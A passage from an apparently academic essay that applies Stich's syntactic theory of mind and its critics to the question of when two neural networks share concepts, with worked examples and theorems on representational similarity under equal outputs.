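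Aydede argues that Stich needs generalisations that are lawlike, hold for many people, and distinguish each belief from the others. The step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is a good candidate for a law, because someone who never made it would hardly have the concept of a bachelor. However, there are far too few such links to distinguish every concept. The step from "tiger" to "dangerous" is common, but people could have the concept of a tiger without making it. Similarly, we infer that a star is a celestial object, but some ancient Greeks apparently took stars to be holes in the celestial spheres through which a cosmic fire shone. As a theorist adds links to tell concepts apart, fewer people make all of them. In Aydede's example, he alone infers that bachelors are neurotic, so if that link counts, nobody else has his concept of a bachelor.

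A defender of Stich can reply that two states need only have *most* of their links in common. Stich did in fact require a state to satisfy only a substantial number of the generalisations. This allows people to share types despite some differences, but, as Aydede notes, it makes the types vague. Stich had complained that content was vague, so he would be giving up one of his reasons for preferring syntax. (He also says that a syntactic theorist can write new laws for people who reason in unfamiliar ways. Aydede asks why a theorist of content can't do the same, as anthropologists seem to when they describe the beliefs of a remote culture.)

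A better reply, for anyone who only wants to compare two particular systems, is that this does not require laws that hold for a whole population. One can list the links in each system and report which match. In old age, Mrs. T has kept her answer about McKinley and her ability to reason from conditionals, but has lost the link from assassination to death. Saying this is more informative than deciding whether she still has "the same" state.

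Networks also avoid a difficulty that Aydede raises for Stich. Aydede doubts that adding links with stimuli would help much, because outside a narrow range no well-defined set of stimuli regularly produces a given belief. The belief a stimulus produces depends on what else the person believes. In a network with fixed weights, a researcher can calculate exactly which activation each input produces. The researcher can therefore compare these links between networks, but still has to decide how closely they must match.

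### Fodor's demand that concepts be shareable

If every link counts towards a concept's identity, probably no two people share any concepts. Fodor thought this refuted the view. In *Concepts* (1998), he required any theory of concepts to treat them as public, meaning that many people can have the same one, because psychological explanations have to generalise. "Thirsty people look for water" covers many people only if many people have the concept of water.

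Fodor also denied that *similar* concepts would be enough. Suppose two people have similar concepts of water if they share most of their beliefs about water. To share the belief that water is wet, they must both have the concepts of water and of wetness. Measuring similarity by counting shared beliefs therefore assumes that some concepts are strictly the same, which is what the appeal to similarity was meant to avoid.

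Fodor's solution was to make a concept's content depend on what it refers to and not on its causal role in reasoning, because he thought causal roles made content depend on everything a person believes. Aydede notices that this fits oddly with Stich's position. Stich thought content already depended on everything a person believes, so he gave up on content and turned to causal roles instead.

The demand for shareability matters just as much for networks. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly differ in some internal link, so a criterion that counted every link would rarely find a shared concept. But Fodor's objection to similarity is weaker here, because a researcher can give both networks the same photographs and compare the results, and whether two photographs are the same does not depend on either network's concepts. This gives a starting point for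 measuring similarity without assuming shared concepts, though similarity above a threshold may still not be transitive.

### Behaviour that only content seems to group together

Stich preferred syntactic theories partly because he thought they could state more generalisations than content-based theories. Egan (2022) disagrees in *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, first published in 1989. She argues that syntactic theories capture no psychological generalisations that content-based theories cannot, and that they seem unable to capture a large class of regularities in behaviour.

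Crane gives the example of greeting a friend, which you can do by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements have little in common physically. They are all greetings because of the contents of the thoughts behind them, and the same punch would express irritation if the thoughts behind it were different. A theory that mentions only movements and uninterpreted internal states seems to have no way to group the greetings together.

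In 1983, Stich admitted that psychology might not yet have a suitable vocabulary for describing behaviour without mentioning content. He gave a better answer in his later reply to Egan, which distinguishes two notions of content. On Egan's account of computational psychology, content connects an abstract description of a mechanism with the ability the theory is supposed to explain. It does not determine which type an internal state belongs to. In a model of vision, for example, a state's content is whatever property of the surroundings it tracks.

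Content of this kind does not depend on a person's other beliefs. Stich observes that Mrs. T's memory loss would have had little or no effect on what her visual system's states tracked, so a vision scientist would describe them the same way before and after her illness. He can therefore accept that psychology needs this kind of content and still doubt that it needs the everyday kind. When interpretability researchers call a unit an airplane detector, they also seem to mean that it tracks airplanes, not that it has a belief about them.

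### Crane's argument that there is no syntax without semantics

Crane also doubts that Stich is entitled to the word "syntax". A brain state has many physical properties, including chemical ones, and only some of them could be syntactic. Fodor can identify the syntactic properties as those through which a state with a certain content leads to inferences and intentional actions. Stich cannot give this answer because he wants to do without content.

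Crane thinks Stich has two options and neither works. The first is to copy ordinary psychology, replacing beliefs and desires with uninterpreted states that do the same jobs. If someone eats an egg because he believes that eggs are wholesome, Stich can replace the belief with a state that merely corresponds to the sentence "Eggs are wholesome". But Stich has to identify this state by what it causes, and eating an egg is itself an intentional action. Someone who made the same movements while hallucinating would not be behaving in the same way.

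The other option is to ignore ordinary psychology and define syntactic properties by whatever laws best describe the system. Crane objects that a railway would then have a syntax too. Engines and carriages combine into well-formed trains, and the timetable contains the rules. The 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is whichever train leaves and arrives at the right times. Nobody would conclude that the railway has a language, so an orderly causal structure is not enough for a syntax.

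A defender of Stich can give up the word "syntactic" and speak only of causal structure. Crane anticipates this and replies that Stich would still need to pick out a structure that is neither semantic nor merely physiological. But the railway example helps Stich when the aim is to compare two systems. Tomorrow's 16.05 may have different carriages from today's, yet it has the same place in the timetable. We could also ask, without supposing that trains mean anything, whether two railways run on the same timetable. Stich does lose the idea that mental states are built from parts as sentences are built from words, but a comparison of networks does not usually depend on that idea.

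Content still enters such a comparison through the outputs. One network's seventh output and another's twelfth both count as "bird" because people labelled them that way. If the labels were lost, a researcher would have to match the outputs by their causal roles, as with hidden neurons. So Crane is right that describing behaviour involves some interpretation, although for a classifier a list of labels provides all the interpretation needed.

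### Devitt's distinction and the choice of level

A defender of Stich can accept Devitt's complaint that fat syntax is really a kind of narrow meaning without changing the criterion, because what we call two states doesn't affect whether they have the same causal links. But this makes Stich's view less radical, since he would be recommending a kind of narrow meaning rather than the abolition of meaning.

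Another of Devitt's points makes comparison harder. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses. Devitt applies this distinction to inference. Two computers might both obey the rule for conditionals but carry it out through different sequences of smaller steps. Both the rule and the smaller steps are syntactic, but they belong to different systems of symbols.

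Two thinkers could therefore have the same syntax at the level of the rule but different syntax at the level of the algorithm. Stich could say that he meant the level at which psychology states its laws. That is a reasonable choice, but then even skinny syntax, which counts only internal links, may ignore differences in how two systems reach their conclusions. A claim that two networks have the same internal roles should specify which steps count.

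### Networks without a separate state for each belief

Stich doubted that either his own account or Fodor's fitted connectionist networks, and he cites his 1990 paper with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon to explain why.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reconstructs Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument, which starts from the claim that ordinary psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own content and effects. On this view, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap and forgot only that he had unplugged the phone, or that Alice went to her office because she wanted to send e-mail, even though she also wanted to speak to her research assistant and might have gone for that reason instead.

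Some networks could have separate states of this kind. If one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, the two units and the connection between them might represent the proposition that dogs have fur. In a distributed network, by contrast, each proposition is spread over many units and connections, and each unit and connection carries information about many propositions. The argument then runs:

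1. A distributed network has no separate, identifiable part that represents a particular proposition.
2. The representation of a particular proposition therefore plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Ordinary psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thought are distributed networks of this kind, ordinary psychology is false.

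Ramsey, Stich and Garon illustrated the problem with two small networks that both store the information that dogs have fur. One learned to judge sixteen statements, including that one, and the other learned the same sixteen and one more. The researchers argued that the many possible networks that store this information need not have anything in common that a theorist could describe in terms of units and weights. This directly challenges the idea that networks can share a belief.

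Egan replies that step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a representation can have effects even if it is spread over a whole network. The experiment on subject-verb agreement in a multilingual model, described earlier, supports her, since adding a direction made up of many neurons changed which sentences the model preferred. But that experiment concerned a grammatical property, and a belief such as Henry's might be harder to isolate. Egan also cites a simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one representation can be added or removed.

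Egan adds that a state can be separate at one level of description without being separate at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she thinks biochemistry would not recognise as a natural unit. This is a poor example, because biochemists know which single letter of DNA the sickle-cell mutation changes. Fodor's comparison with tallness is a better example, since tallness can be a real cause even if the genes behind it are a mixed collection.

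Egan's reply makes it plausible that a distributed network could have beliefs, but it doesn't give a criterion for when two networks have the *same* belief. If their underlying states had nothing in common, we could group them only by behaviour or content. Stich faces a similar problem, because his method starts by mapping separate brain states to formulas, and a distributed network may not have separate states to map. To apply his distinctions to networks, we must first decide what counts as a state. The most natural choice is a pattern of activation, which may involve many neurons.

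### Three pairs of networks

With that choice made, we can apply the different ways of sorting states to three pairs of networks. In the verdicts below, we apply Stich's distinctions, but the verdicts are not his own. For the sake of comparison, we also assume that a network's states have content.

| Pair | Behaviour | Narrow content | Fat syntax | Skinny syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A network and a copy with its neurons reordered | same | same | same | same |
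| (b) Two networks with equal outputs but different internal steps | same | same in brackets; different if content is conceptual role | different | different |
| (c) An image-trained and a text-trained network that classify the same things | same, once someone has matched the inputs | same in brackets; otherwise open | different | open |

For pair (a), suppose an engineer swaps two hidden neurons in the copy and moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them. Every activation keeps its causes and effects, but those of the two swapped neurons now occur in different positions. Stich allows the mapping from physical states to formulas to vary between thinkers, so the swap makes no difference to either kind of syntax. Crane similarly allows that, in Fodor's mental language, different physical shapes might have the same syntactic property in different people.

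As an example of pair (b), suppose that two networks each receive four inputs for whether an animal has feathers, has a beak, has wings and hatched from an egg, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both classify the animal as a bird only if all four inputs are 1. Each neuron takes two numbers p and q and computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

- The chain network first combines feathers with beak, then combines the result with wings, and finally combines that result with hatching.
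- The branching network combines feathers with beak and, separately, wings with hatching. It then combines the two results.

The networks agree on all sixteen possible inputs, but their internal links differ. Suppose the input describes an ostrich, and a researcher switches off the neuron for feathers and beak. In the chain network, the next hidden neuron switches off too, because it depends on the first, but in the branching network the neuron for wings and hatching stays on. Both networks now fail to recognise the ostrich, so the difference shows up only in the hidden neurons. Because only the chain network has a causal link between its hidden neurons, the networks differ in both skinny and fat syntax.

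Devitt's point about levels applies here. If we list only the four inputs and the final answer, both networks obey the same rule. They differ only if the hidden neurons count as internal states. Devitt might not count them as thoughts, because he treats the stages between sensory input and a thought as a single input process. Stich's definitions refer more broadly to internal states, so they can cover hidden neurons.

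Two networks can have the same skinny syntax but different fat syntax. Suppose the example had two chain networks, and the second combined the inputs in the reverse order, starting with hatching and wings. Both networks give the same output for every input. The links among the hidden neurons and the output also have the same pattern in both, so their skinny syntax is the same. Their fat syntax differs because the first hidden neuron responds to feathers and a beak in the first network, and to wings and hatching in the second. A butterfly, which has wings and hatched from an egg, activates that neuron only in the second network.

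In pair (c), one network classifies photographs and the other classifies written descriptions. They have no inputs in common, so we cannot compare their behaviour until someone matches each photograph with a description. That person has to judge that the photograph and the description are about the same kind of thing. The behavioural comparison therefore relies on content from the start, much as Crane would expect.

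The two networks resemble Stich and Helen Keller, whose beliefs about a cat had the same content but different links with the senses. If both networks' "bird" states are about birds, they have the same narrow content in Stich's bracketed sense. They may not have the same narrow content in Fodor's sense, which is a function from contexts to broad contents. On a planet where the animals that look like birds are not the ones that people write about as "birds", the two states might be about different animals. Their fat syntax differs under either definition, because pixels affect one state and words affect the other.

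Whether two networks have the same skinny syntax depends on how each network's states for birds, wings, flight and so on affect one another, and only investigating the two networks could settle that. Block's example of cats and dogs suggests a difficulty. If each network has only a few concepts with similar links, there may be several equally good ways to match them, including one that pairs "cat" with "dog". A larger and less regular set of links would leave fewer possible matches.

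The pairs also show why equal behaviour is not the same as equal narrow content. The networks in pair (b) respond identically to every input, but their narrow content differs if narrow content is conceptual role. A test of outputs alone would group these two networks together and separate Keller from Stich, whichever account of narrow content is correct.

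## What identical outputs do and do not fix inside a network

The chain and branching networks give the same output for every input, but they were designed to combine the four facts about an animal in different orders. The internal structure of networks trained on examples may vary just as much, or the task may largely determine it. How much it can vary depends on how closely the networks' outputs have to agree and on which layer we compare.

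### Grades of behavioural equivalence

Two networks behave alike in the weakest sense if they are equally accurate. If each classifies 90 out of 100 photographs correctly, they may fail on different photographs and so disagree about as many as 20. A stricter requirement is that they give the same answer for every input in a test set. Stricter still is that they give the same probabilities. Most classifiers and language models calculate these from their scores with a formula called softmax:

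pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)),

where sᵢ is the score for class i and pᵢ is its probability. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the strictest requirement is that the scores themselves are equal. The table shows how four networks might respond to one photograph of a sparrow.

| Network | Scores (bird, bat, lorry) | Probabilities | Compared with A |
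|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | |
| B | 5, 4, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | same probabilities |
| C | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | same answer, more confident |
| D | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | same answer, different runner-up |

Two networks can give identical outputs on a short list of inputs and very different outputs elsewhere. In the XOR task, a network receives two numbers x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Both |x − y| and 1 − |x + y − 1| give the right output for all four possible inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) the first is 0 and the second is 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network can compute either function with two hidden ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

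In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, training from random starting points produced six two-neuron networks that solve XOR. They fall into two families that compute different functions, and the two families' patterns of similarity among hidden activations are nearly uncorrelated. A network with one hidden ReLU neuron can't solve XOR, so these differences don't come from spare neurons.

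### A stretched neuron

Two networks can produce equal scores on every possible input and still have different hidden activations. For example, a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has hidden activation h = W₁x and output W₂h. In one version, both weight matrices are the identity, so the hidden activation and the output both equal x. In the other, W₁ = diag(1, 10) multiplies the second number by ten and W₂ = diag(1, 0.1) divides it by ten, so the output is still x.

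| Input | Hidden activation, identity version | Hidden activation, stretched version | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |

A common way to compare two activations is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, in the identity version and 1/√101, or about 0.10, in the stretched version. For (0, 1) and (1, 1), it rises from 0.71 to 0.995. The activation for (1, 1) is therefore equally similar to the other two in the identity version, but in the stretched version it points in nearly the same direction as the one for (0, 1) and is nearly at right angles to the one for (1, 0).

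For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁, and so every output, unchanged. If Q rotates the hidden space by 45 degrees, this preserves the geometry, since all the cosines stay the same, but each hidden neuron now responds to both inputs instead of one. Stretching changes the geometry, but each neuron keeps the same causes and effects, and only their strengths change. If we count neurons as internal states, the rotation therefore changes their fat syntax, while the stretch arguably does not.

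### Four kinds of solution and an elephant

Linear networks are too simple for most tasks, but mathematicians can solve their equations exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every setting of the weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. They distinguished four classes, some of which overlap:

- *General linear solutions* are all the settings with the lowest training error.
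- *Least-squares solutions* are those whose overall map W₂W₁ has the smallest norm (the sum of its squared entries). Their outputs ignore any input direction that never occurs in the training data.
- *Minimum representation-norm solutions* have the smallest total of squared hidden activations and squared output weights.
- *Minimum weight-norm solutions* have the smallest total of squared weights in both layers.

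General and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden geometry. Braun and colleagues showed this with a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task as well as any others but make the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The distance between two items' activations then depends on their places in the elephant, not in the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call such a representation task-agnostic.

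In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine how similar each pair of hidden activations is, so solutions within a class differ only by a rotation or reflection. These representations are task-specific. In the hierarchy task, minimum representation-norm solutions place items closer together the nearer they are in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm geometry also reflects how similar the inputs are. In the toy example, the squared weights add up to 4, the minimum, in the identity version and to 102.01 in the stretched version. Every solution that reaches the minimum is a rotation or reflection of the identity version, so all of them have the cosine of 0.71.

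Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks don't need task-specific representations to perform well on new data or to be robust to noisy inputs, so neither need explains why trained linear networks have them. Input noise with variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error. This term depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, so for a given map it is the same however the work is divided between the layers.

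When suitably scaled noise is added to the weights, only minimum representation-norm solutions are as robust as possible. The expected error is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant, where X contains the training inputs, and these solutions minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². In the toy example, adding 0.01 to the weight from the second hidden neuron to the second output changes that output for the input (0, 1) by 0.01 in the identity version but by 0.1 in the stretched version. The stretched version is less sensitive to errors in W₁, but not by enough to compensate. If every weight has errors of the same size, the average squared error in that output is about 50 times as large in the stretched version as in the identity version.

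Ordinary training may favour small weights, through explicit penalties or as a side effect of the learning algorithm. This preference might lead separately trained networks to similar representations, but it doesn't guarantee that. Braun and colleagues call the preference an inductive bias rather than a general principle, and warn against assuming that networks that compute the same function have the same representations.

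They also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping its answer the same for every training image, though the scores behind those answers could change. In a stricter test, they kept the outputs exactly the same with edits such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Those edits still produced a task-agnostic geometry. As in the linear case, networks with added, duplicated or rescaled neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals when their weights were noisy.

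### What equal scores fix in the last hidden layer

The identity and stretched versions have different geometries, but one matrix, diag(1, 10), turns every hidden activation of the former into that of the latter. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that such a matrix must exist for the last hidden layers of any two networks with equal scores, under certain conditions. Let h(x) and h′(x) be the two networks' activations in that layer, each a list of d numbers. Let R and R′ be the readout matrices that turn these activations into scores. The theorem assumes that:

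- the scores are equal, so that Rh(x) = R′h′(x), for every input x in some set;
- the activations h(x) for those inputs span the whole d-dimensional space, so that they aren't confined to a line, plane or other smaller space through the origin;
- R and R′ both have rank d, so that every direction in the hidden space affects at least one score.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix G such that h′(x) = Gh(x) for every input in the set, and R′ = RG⁻¹. The proof is short:

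1. Because R has rank d, we can choose d classes whose rows in R are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a mixture of the others. These rows form an invertible square matrix V.
2. Let V′ contain the rows of R′ for the same classes. If some mixture of these rows were zero, the same mixture of scores would be zero for every input, in both networks. Since the activations h(x) span the space, that mixture of the rows of V would also have to be zero, which contradicts step 1. So V′ is invertible too.
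3. Equal scores for these classes mean that V′h′(x) = Vh(x). Therefore h′(x) = V′⁻¹Vh(x), and G is V′⁻¹V.
4. No other matrix would do, because a matrix is fixed by what it does to a set of vectors that spans the space. The same reasoning gives R′G = R.

If only the output probabilities of two networks are equal, an invertible matrix still relates their hidden activations, provided the differences between the rows of each readout span the hidden space. The readout rows may also all shift by the same vector. If the readout adds a constant to each score, the hidden activations may shift too, making the relation affine.

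The theorem has a direct consequence for concepts. Suppose a linear probe with weights w detects birds from h(x). Since h(x) = G⁻¹h′(x), a probe on the other network can calculate exactly the same number from h′(x). Any concept that a linear probe can read from the last hidden layer of one network can therefore be read from the last hidden layer of the other, even if the two layers have very different geometries. (Lee and Kondor use related results to transfer probes between language models.)

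The condition on rank explains how the digit classifier could represent elephants internally without changing its outputs. It had 1,024 hidden neurons but only ten classes, so its readout had a rank of at most ten, and activations could change in more than a thousand directions without affecting any score. Language models have many more outputs. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons in its last hidden layer, so its readout can respond to changes in every direction.

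### When outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal outputs, but Lee and Kondor show that the theorem still holds approximately when the outputs are close. If the scores differ by at most ε (as a root mean square over the inputs), some matrix turns one network's activations into the other's with an error of at most ε/σ. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the readout, which measures how strongly the readout responds to the direction it detects most weakly. In the stretched version, σ is 0.1, so a difference of 0.01 in the scores allows an error of up to 0.1 in the hidden layer.

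Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less than identical ones. Researchers usually measure the gap between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/pᵢ′), averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map can match their last hidden layers.

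In their construction, each class has a readout vector of the same length ρ, and the activations for a class form a cluster in the direction of its vector. To make another network, they shuffle the vectors among the classes and move each cluster along with its vector. Both networks still give the highest probability to the same class for each input, but the shuffle changes which classes are neighbours and therefore which class comes second, as with networks A and D in the table of sparrow scores. As ρ grows, each network gives almost all the probability to its top class, so differences in how the networks rank the other classes add very little to the KL divergence. In a numerical example, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related activations stayed at about 0.001.

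Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real image classifiers trained to sort photographs into ten classes using only two numbers in the last hidden layer. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the similarity score was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform almost equally well with different representations. It is weaker evidence that representations can differ when output probabilities are nearly equal, because the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, and squeezing ten classes into two dimensions may make such rearrangements unusually easy.

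A better measure has to give weight to the unlikely classes. The 2025 paper defines a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probabilities. It proves that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity can't usefully exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For the image classifiers, the distance was about 1.55, well above the threshold of 0.25.

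A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure, the root mean square difference between the two networks' scores after subtracting each input's average score. It proves that if this difference is small, the networks' representations are nearly linearly related, although the guarantee weakens if the scores vary little in some direction.

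The follow-up also tested distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The usual method minimises the KL divergence between their probabilities. Students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions yet lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students that learned to match the teacher's scores preserved those concepts much better. This result makes it harder to infer shared concepts from shared behaviour. The students trained on probabilities had learned from the teacher's own outputs, an advantage that separately trained networks lack, yet their predictions still did not show which concepts they had lost.

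### From the last layer to the middle

Lee and Kondor's theorem does not cover middle layers, because its proof depends on the scores being a linear function of the activations. Nonlinear layers, which may differ between the two networks, separate a middle layer from the scores, so equal scores no longer give a set of linear equations to solve. The theorem's conclusion fails for the hidden layers of the chain and branching networks. Neither of the chain network's hidden neurons depends on whether the animal hatched from an egg, but one of the branching network's does, so no map, linear or not, could calculate the branching network's hidden activations from the chain network's.

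We can't conclude anything about middle layers without a further assumption about the layers above them. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that the later layers nearly preserve distances, never stretching or shrinking a small gap between activations by more than a factor of 1 + L. If training also fixes the network's outputs, the middle activations of any two fully trained networks agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²), which is zero when L is 0. In the stretched version of the toy network, the readout shrinks one direction tenfold, so L is 9 and the error term is almost 10 times a constant, which guarantees very little.

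Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to test, though they point to common training techniques that push networks towards it. The condition seems least plausible for classifiers, whose later layers have to place very different photographs of birds close together and so can't preserve all the distances between the photographs.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They distinguish two kinds of agreement between layers, both based on the units' weighted sums before the nonlinear function. In weak alignment, an affine map turns one network's weighted sums into the other's. In strong alignment, each unit in one network matches a unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Their main result is that weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one, for every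 axis (a single unit's direction) that the task uses.

A ReLU neuron's output is flat while its weighted sum z is negative and rises once z is positive, so it bends at z = 0. Suppose one network has two units with sums z₁ and z₂, and the other has the same sums rotated by 45 degrees. In a linear network, the next layer could undo the rotation. With ReLU, the first network's outputs bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and the second's bend along the diagonals z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, but no choice of weights can move a bend. An invertible affine map can't move, create or remove one either, so the next layers cannot be weakly aligned.

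In general, if the next layers are weakly aligned, the bends must be in the same places in both networks. Each bend lies where one unit's sum is zero, and two affine functions that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other. So each unit's sum in one network must be a multiple of a unit's sum in the other.

This works only if the bends have visible effects. For ReLU, Yamins and Nayebi call an axis *used* if the unit's sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives the unit's output nonzero weight. A unit whose sum is always positive acts as a linear unit, and one whose sum is always negative always outputs zero, so neither produces a bend. The proof also requires different units to bend in different places.

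Let d be the number of units in a layer, and let m be the smallest number of used axes the layer can have in any network of the same design that performs the task equally well. At least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must then have a match in the other network. For a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match if m is 800, but only 5% if m is 50. More may match in practice.

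In another theorem, agreement spreads upstream from the last layer, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and every layer is minimal (roughly, none of its units is redundant), then every earlier layer is strongly aligned. Equal scores are enough for weak alignment at the last layer, so under these conditions equal behaviour would fix the individual units in every earlier layer, apart from their order and scale.

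There are exceptions, such as networks in which several layers cancel each other out, but a network with random weights would almost certainly not be one. Training doesn't choose weights at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions.

There is some evidence that zippering happens. Thobani and colleagues trained several image classifiers from different random starting points. Linear maps between the networks worked well on each layer's weighted sums, less well after the nonlinear function, and well again on the next layer's sums. This fits the theory, which predicts that used bends push the networks apart and the next layer brings them back together. However, the result shows only linear agreement, not a match between single units.

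The small networks described earlier show which conditions matter. The chain and branching networks give equal outputs even for fractional inputs between 0 and 1, because both calculate max(0, *s* − 3), where *s* is the sum of the four inputs. A single neuron could do that, so neither network is minimal in the ordinary sense, and their hidden neurons bend only where the output is zero. The XOR networks have no spare neurons, but their task has only four possible inputs, too few to show where a function bends. A demanding task is therefore not enough, because the networks must also agree on a rich enough set of inputs.

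Two networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, the known ways of changing the weights of a network with one hidden layer without changing its function all consist of adding, duplicating or rescaling features. None of these can remove a bend in the function itself, so at least one neuron must always produce it. This is close to what Yamins and Nayebi prove, and it shows the limits of their conclusion. Even if every used unit has a match, one network may have a hundred copies of a unit that occurs once in the other, and its pattern of similarity will be different.

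### How far language models meet the conditions

Some pairs of language models have exactly equal outputs, such as each of Karasan's five models and its rotated copy. Lee and Kondor's theorem requires two models to have the same scores and the same number of hidden dimensions. Models from different companies usually differ in hidden-layer size and in the tokens they use, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

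Two training runs of one design would have matching sizes, but training a language model to predict text mainly brings its probabilities close to those in the data, as measured by KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found that KL divergence can miss large differences when only a few next tokens are plausible, as is the case in most contexts. In a 2026 follow-up, they showed that if no token's probability falls below τ, the squared difference in scores is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million. Anyone comparing two language models should therefore compare their scores for unlikely tokens as well as their predictions or losses.

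The conditions for middle layers are harder to check. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is moderate or high in large trained networks because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added units are useful. This evidence is indirect at best, because the ratio compares a network with the narrowest one that would perform equally well, whereas scaling studies compare networks that perform differently. A wide network might also perform better because spare units make training easier. Yamins and Nayebi propose more direct tests, such as removing units or retraining a network with a narrower layer. If a model performed just as well after retraining with half the units in one layer, m/d for that layer would be at most one half.

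The result also covers only some parts of a language model. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that single units should match inside the small feed-forward networks within each layer, and that whole attention heads should match too. Linear agreement can spread up the residual stream, but its individual coordinates need not match, which fits with Karasan's success in rotating them. Failing to find matching units in the residual stream therefore does not refute the theory.

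The theorem also does not strictly apply to real text. Its proof assumes that activations fill a region around each bend, but text consists of separate tokens, so it produces only separate points. Enough varied text may produce points dense enough to locate the bends in practice, but this is an extra assumption.

Trained networks may still be more alike than these worst cases suggest. In experiments by Nielsen and colleagues (2025), networks trained on an artificial classification task became more similar in both their log-probabilities and their representations as their layers widened from 16 to 256 neurons. Wider networks can differ in more ways, so training must have favoured similar solutions. However, the representations had only two dimensions, and the task had at most 18 classes.

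## Sameness as similar geometry

Equal outputs are weak evidence about a network's middle layers unless further conditions hold, so comparing hidden activations directly may be a better way to tell whether two networks share a concept. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory of meaning, called state-space semantics, that would justify this comparison. In this theory, a concept is a position or region in a space of activations, and two concepts are similar in meaning to the extent that they lie close together.

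### Concepts as positions

Churchland illustrated the idea with a space for faces. Each axis measures one property, such as the width of the nose, so every face is a point and similar-looking faces are near each other. He drew three axes but thought people probably use at least twenty. The theory fits several findings that Laakso and Cottrell (1998) list in *How Can I Know What You Think?*: different people judge similarity in much the same way, people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

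Comparing positions across two networks is harder. In 1992, Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes have the same meanings. To decide whether axes in different networks have the same meaning, we need a criterion for sameness of meaning, which is what we were looking for. The problem looks even worse if one network has three hidden neurons and the other has ten, because some axes then have no counterpart.

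In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) give an example in which you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space therefore has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara that mine lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how similar our concepts of Nebraska then are. They had earlier called this kind of difficulty the collateral information problem, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* returns to it in light of Laakso and Cottrell's work.

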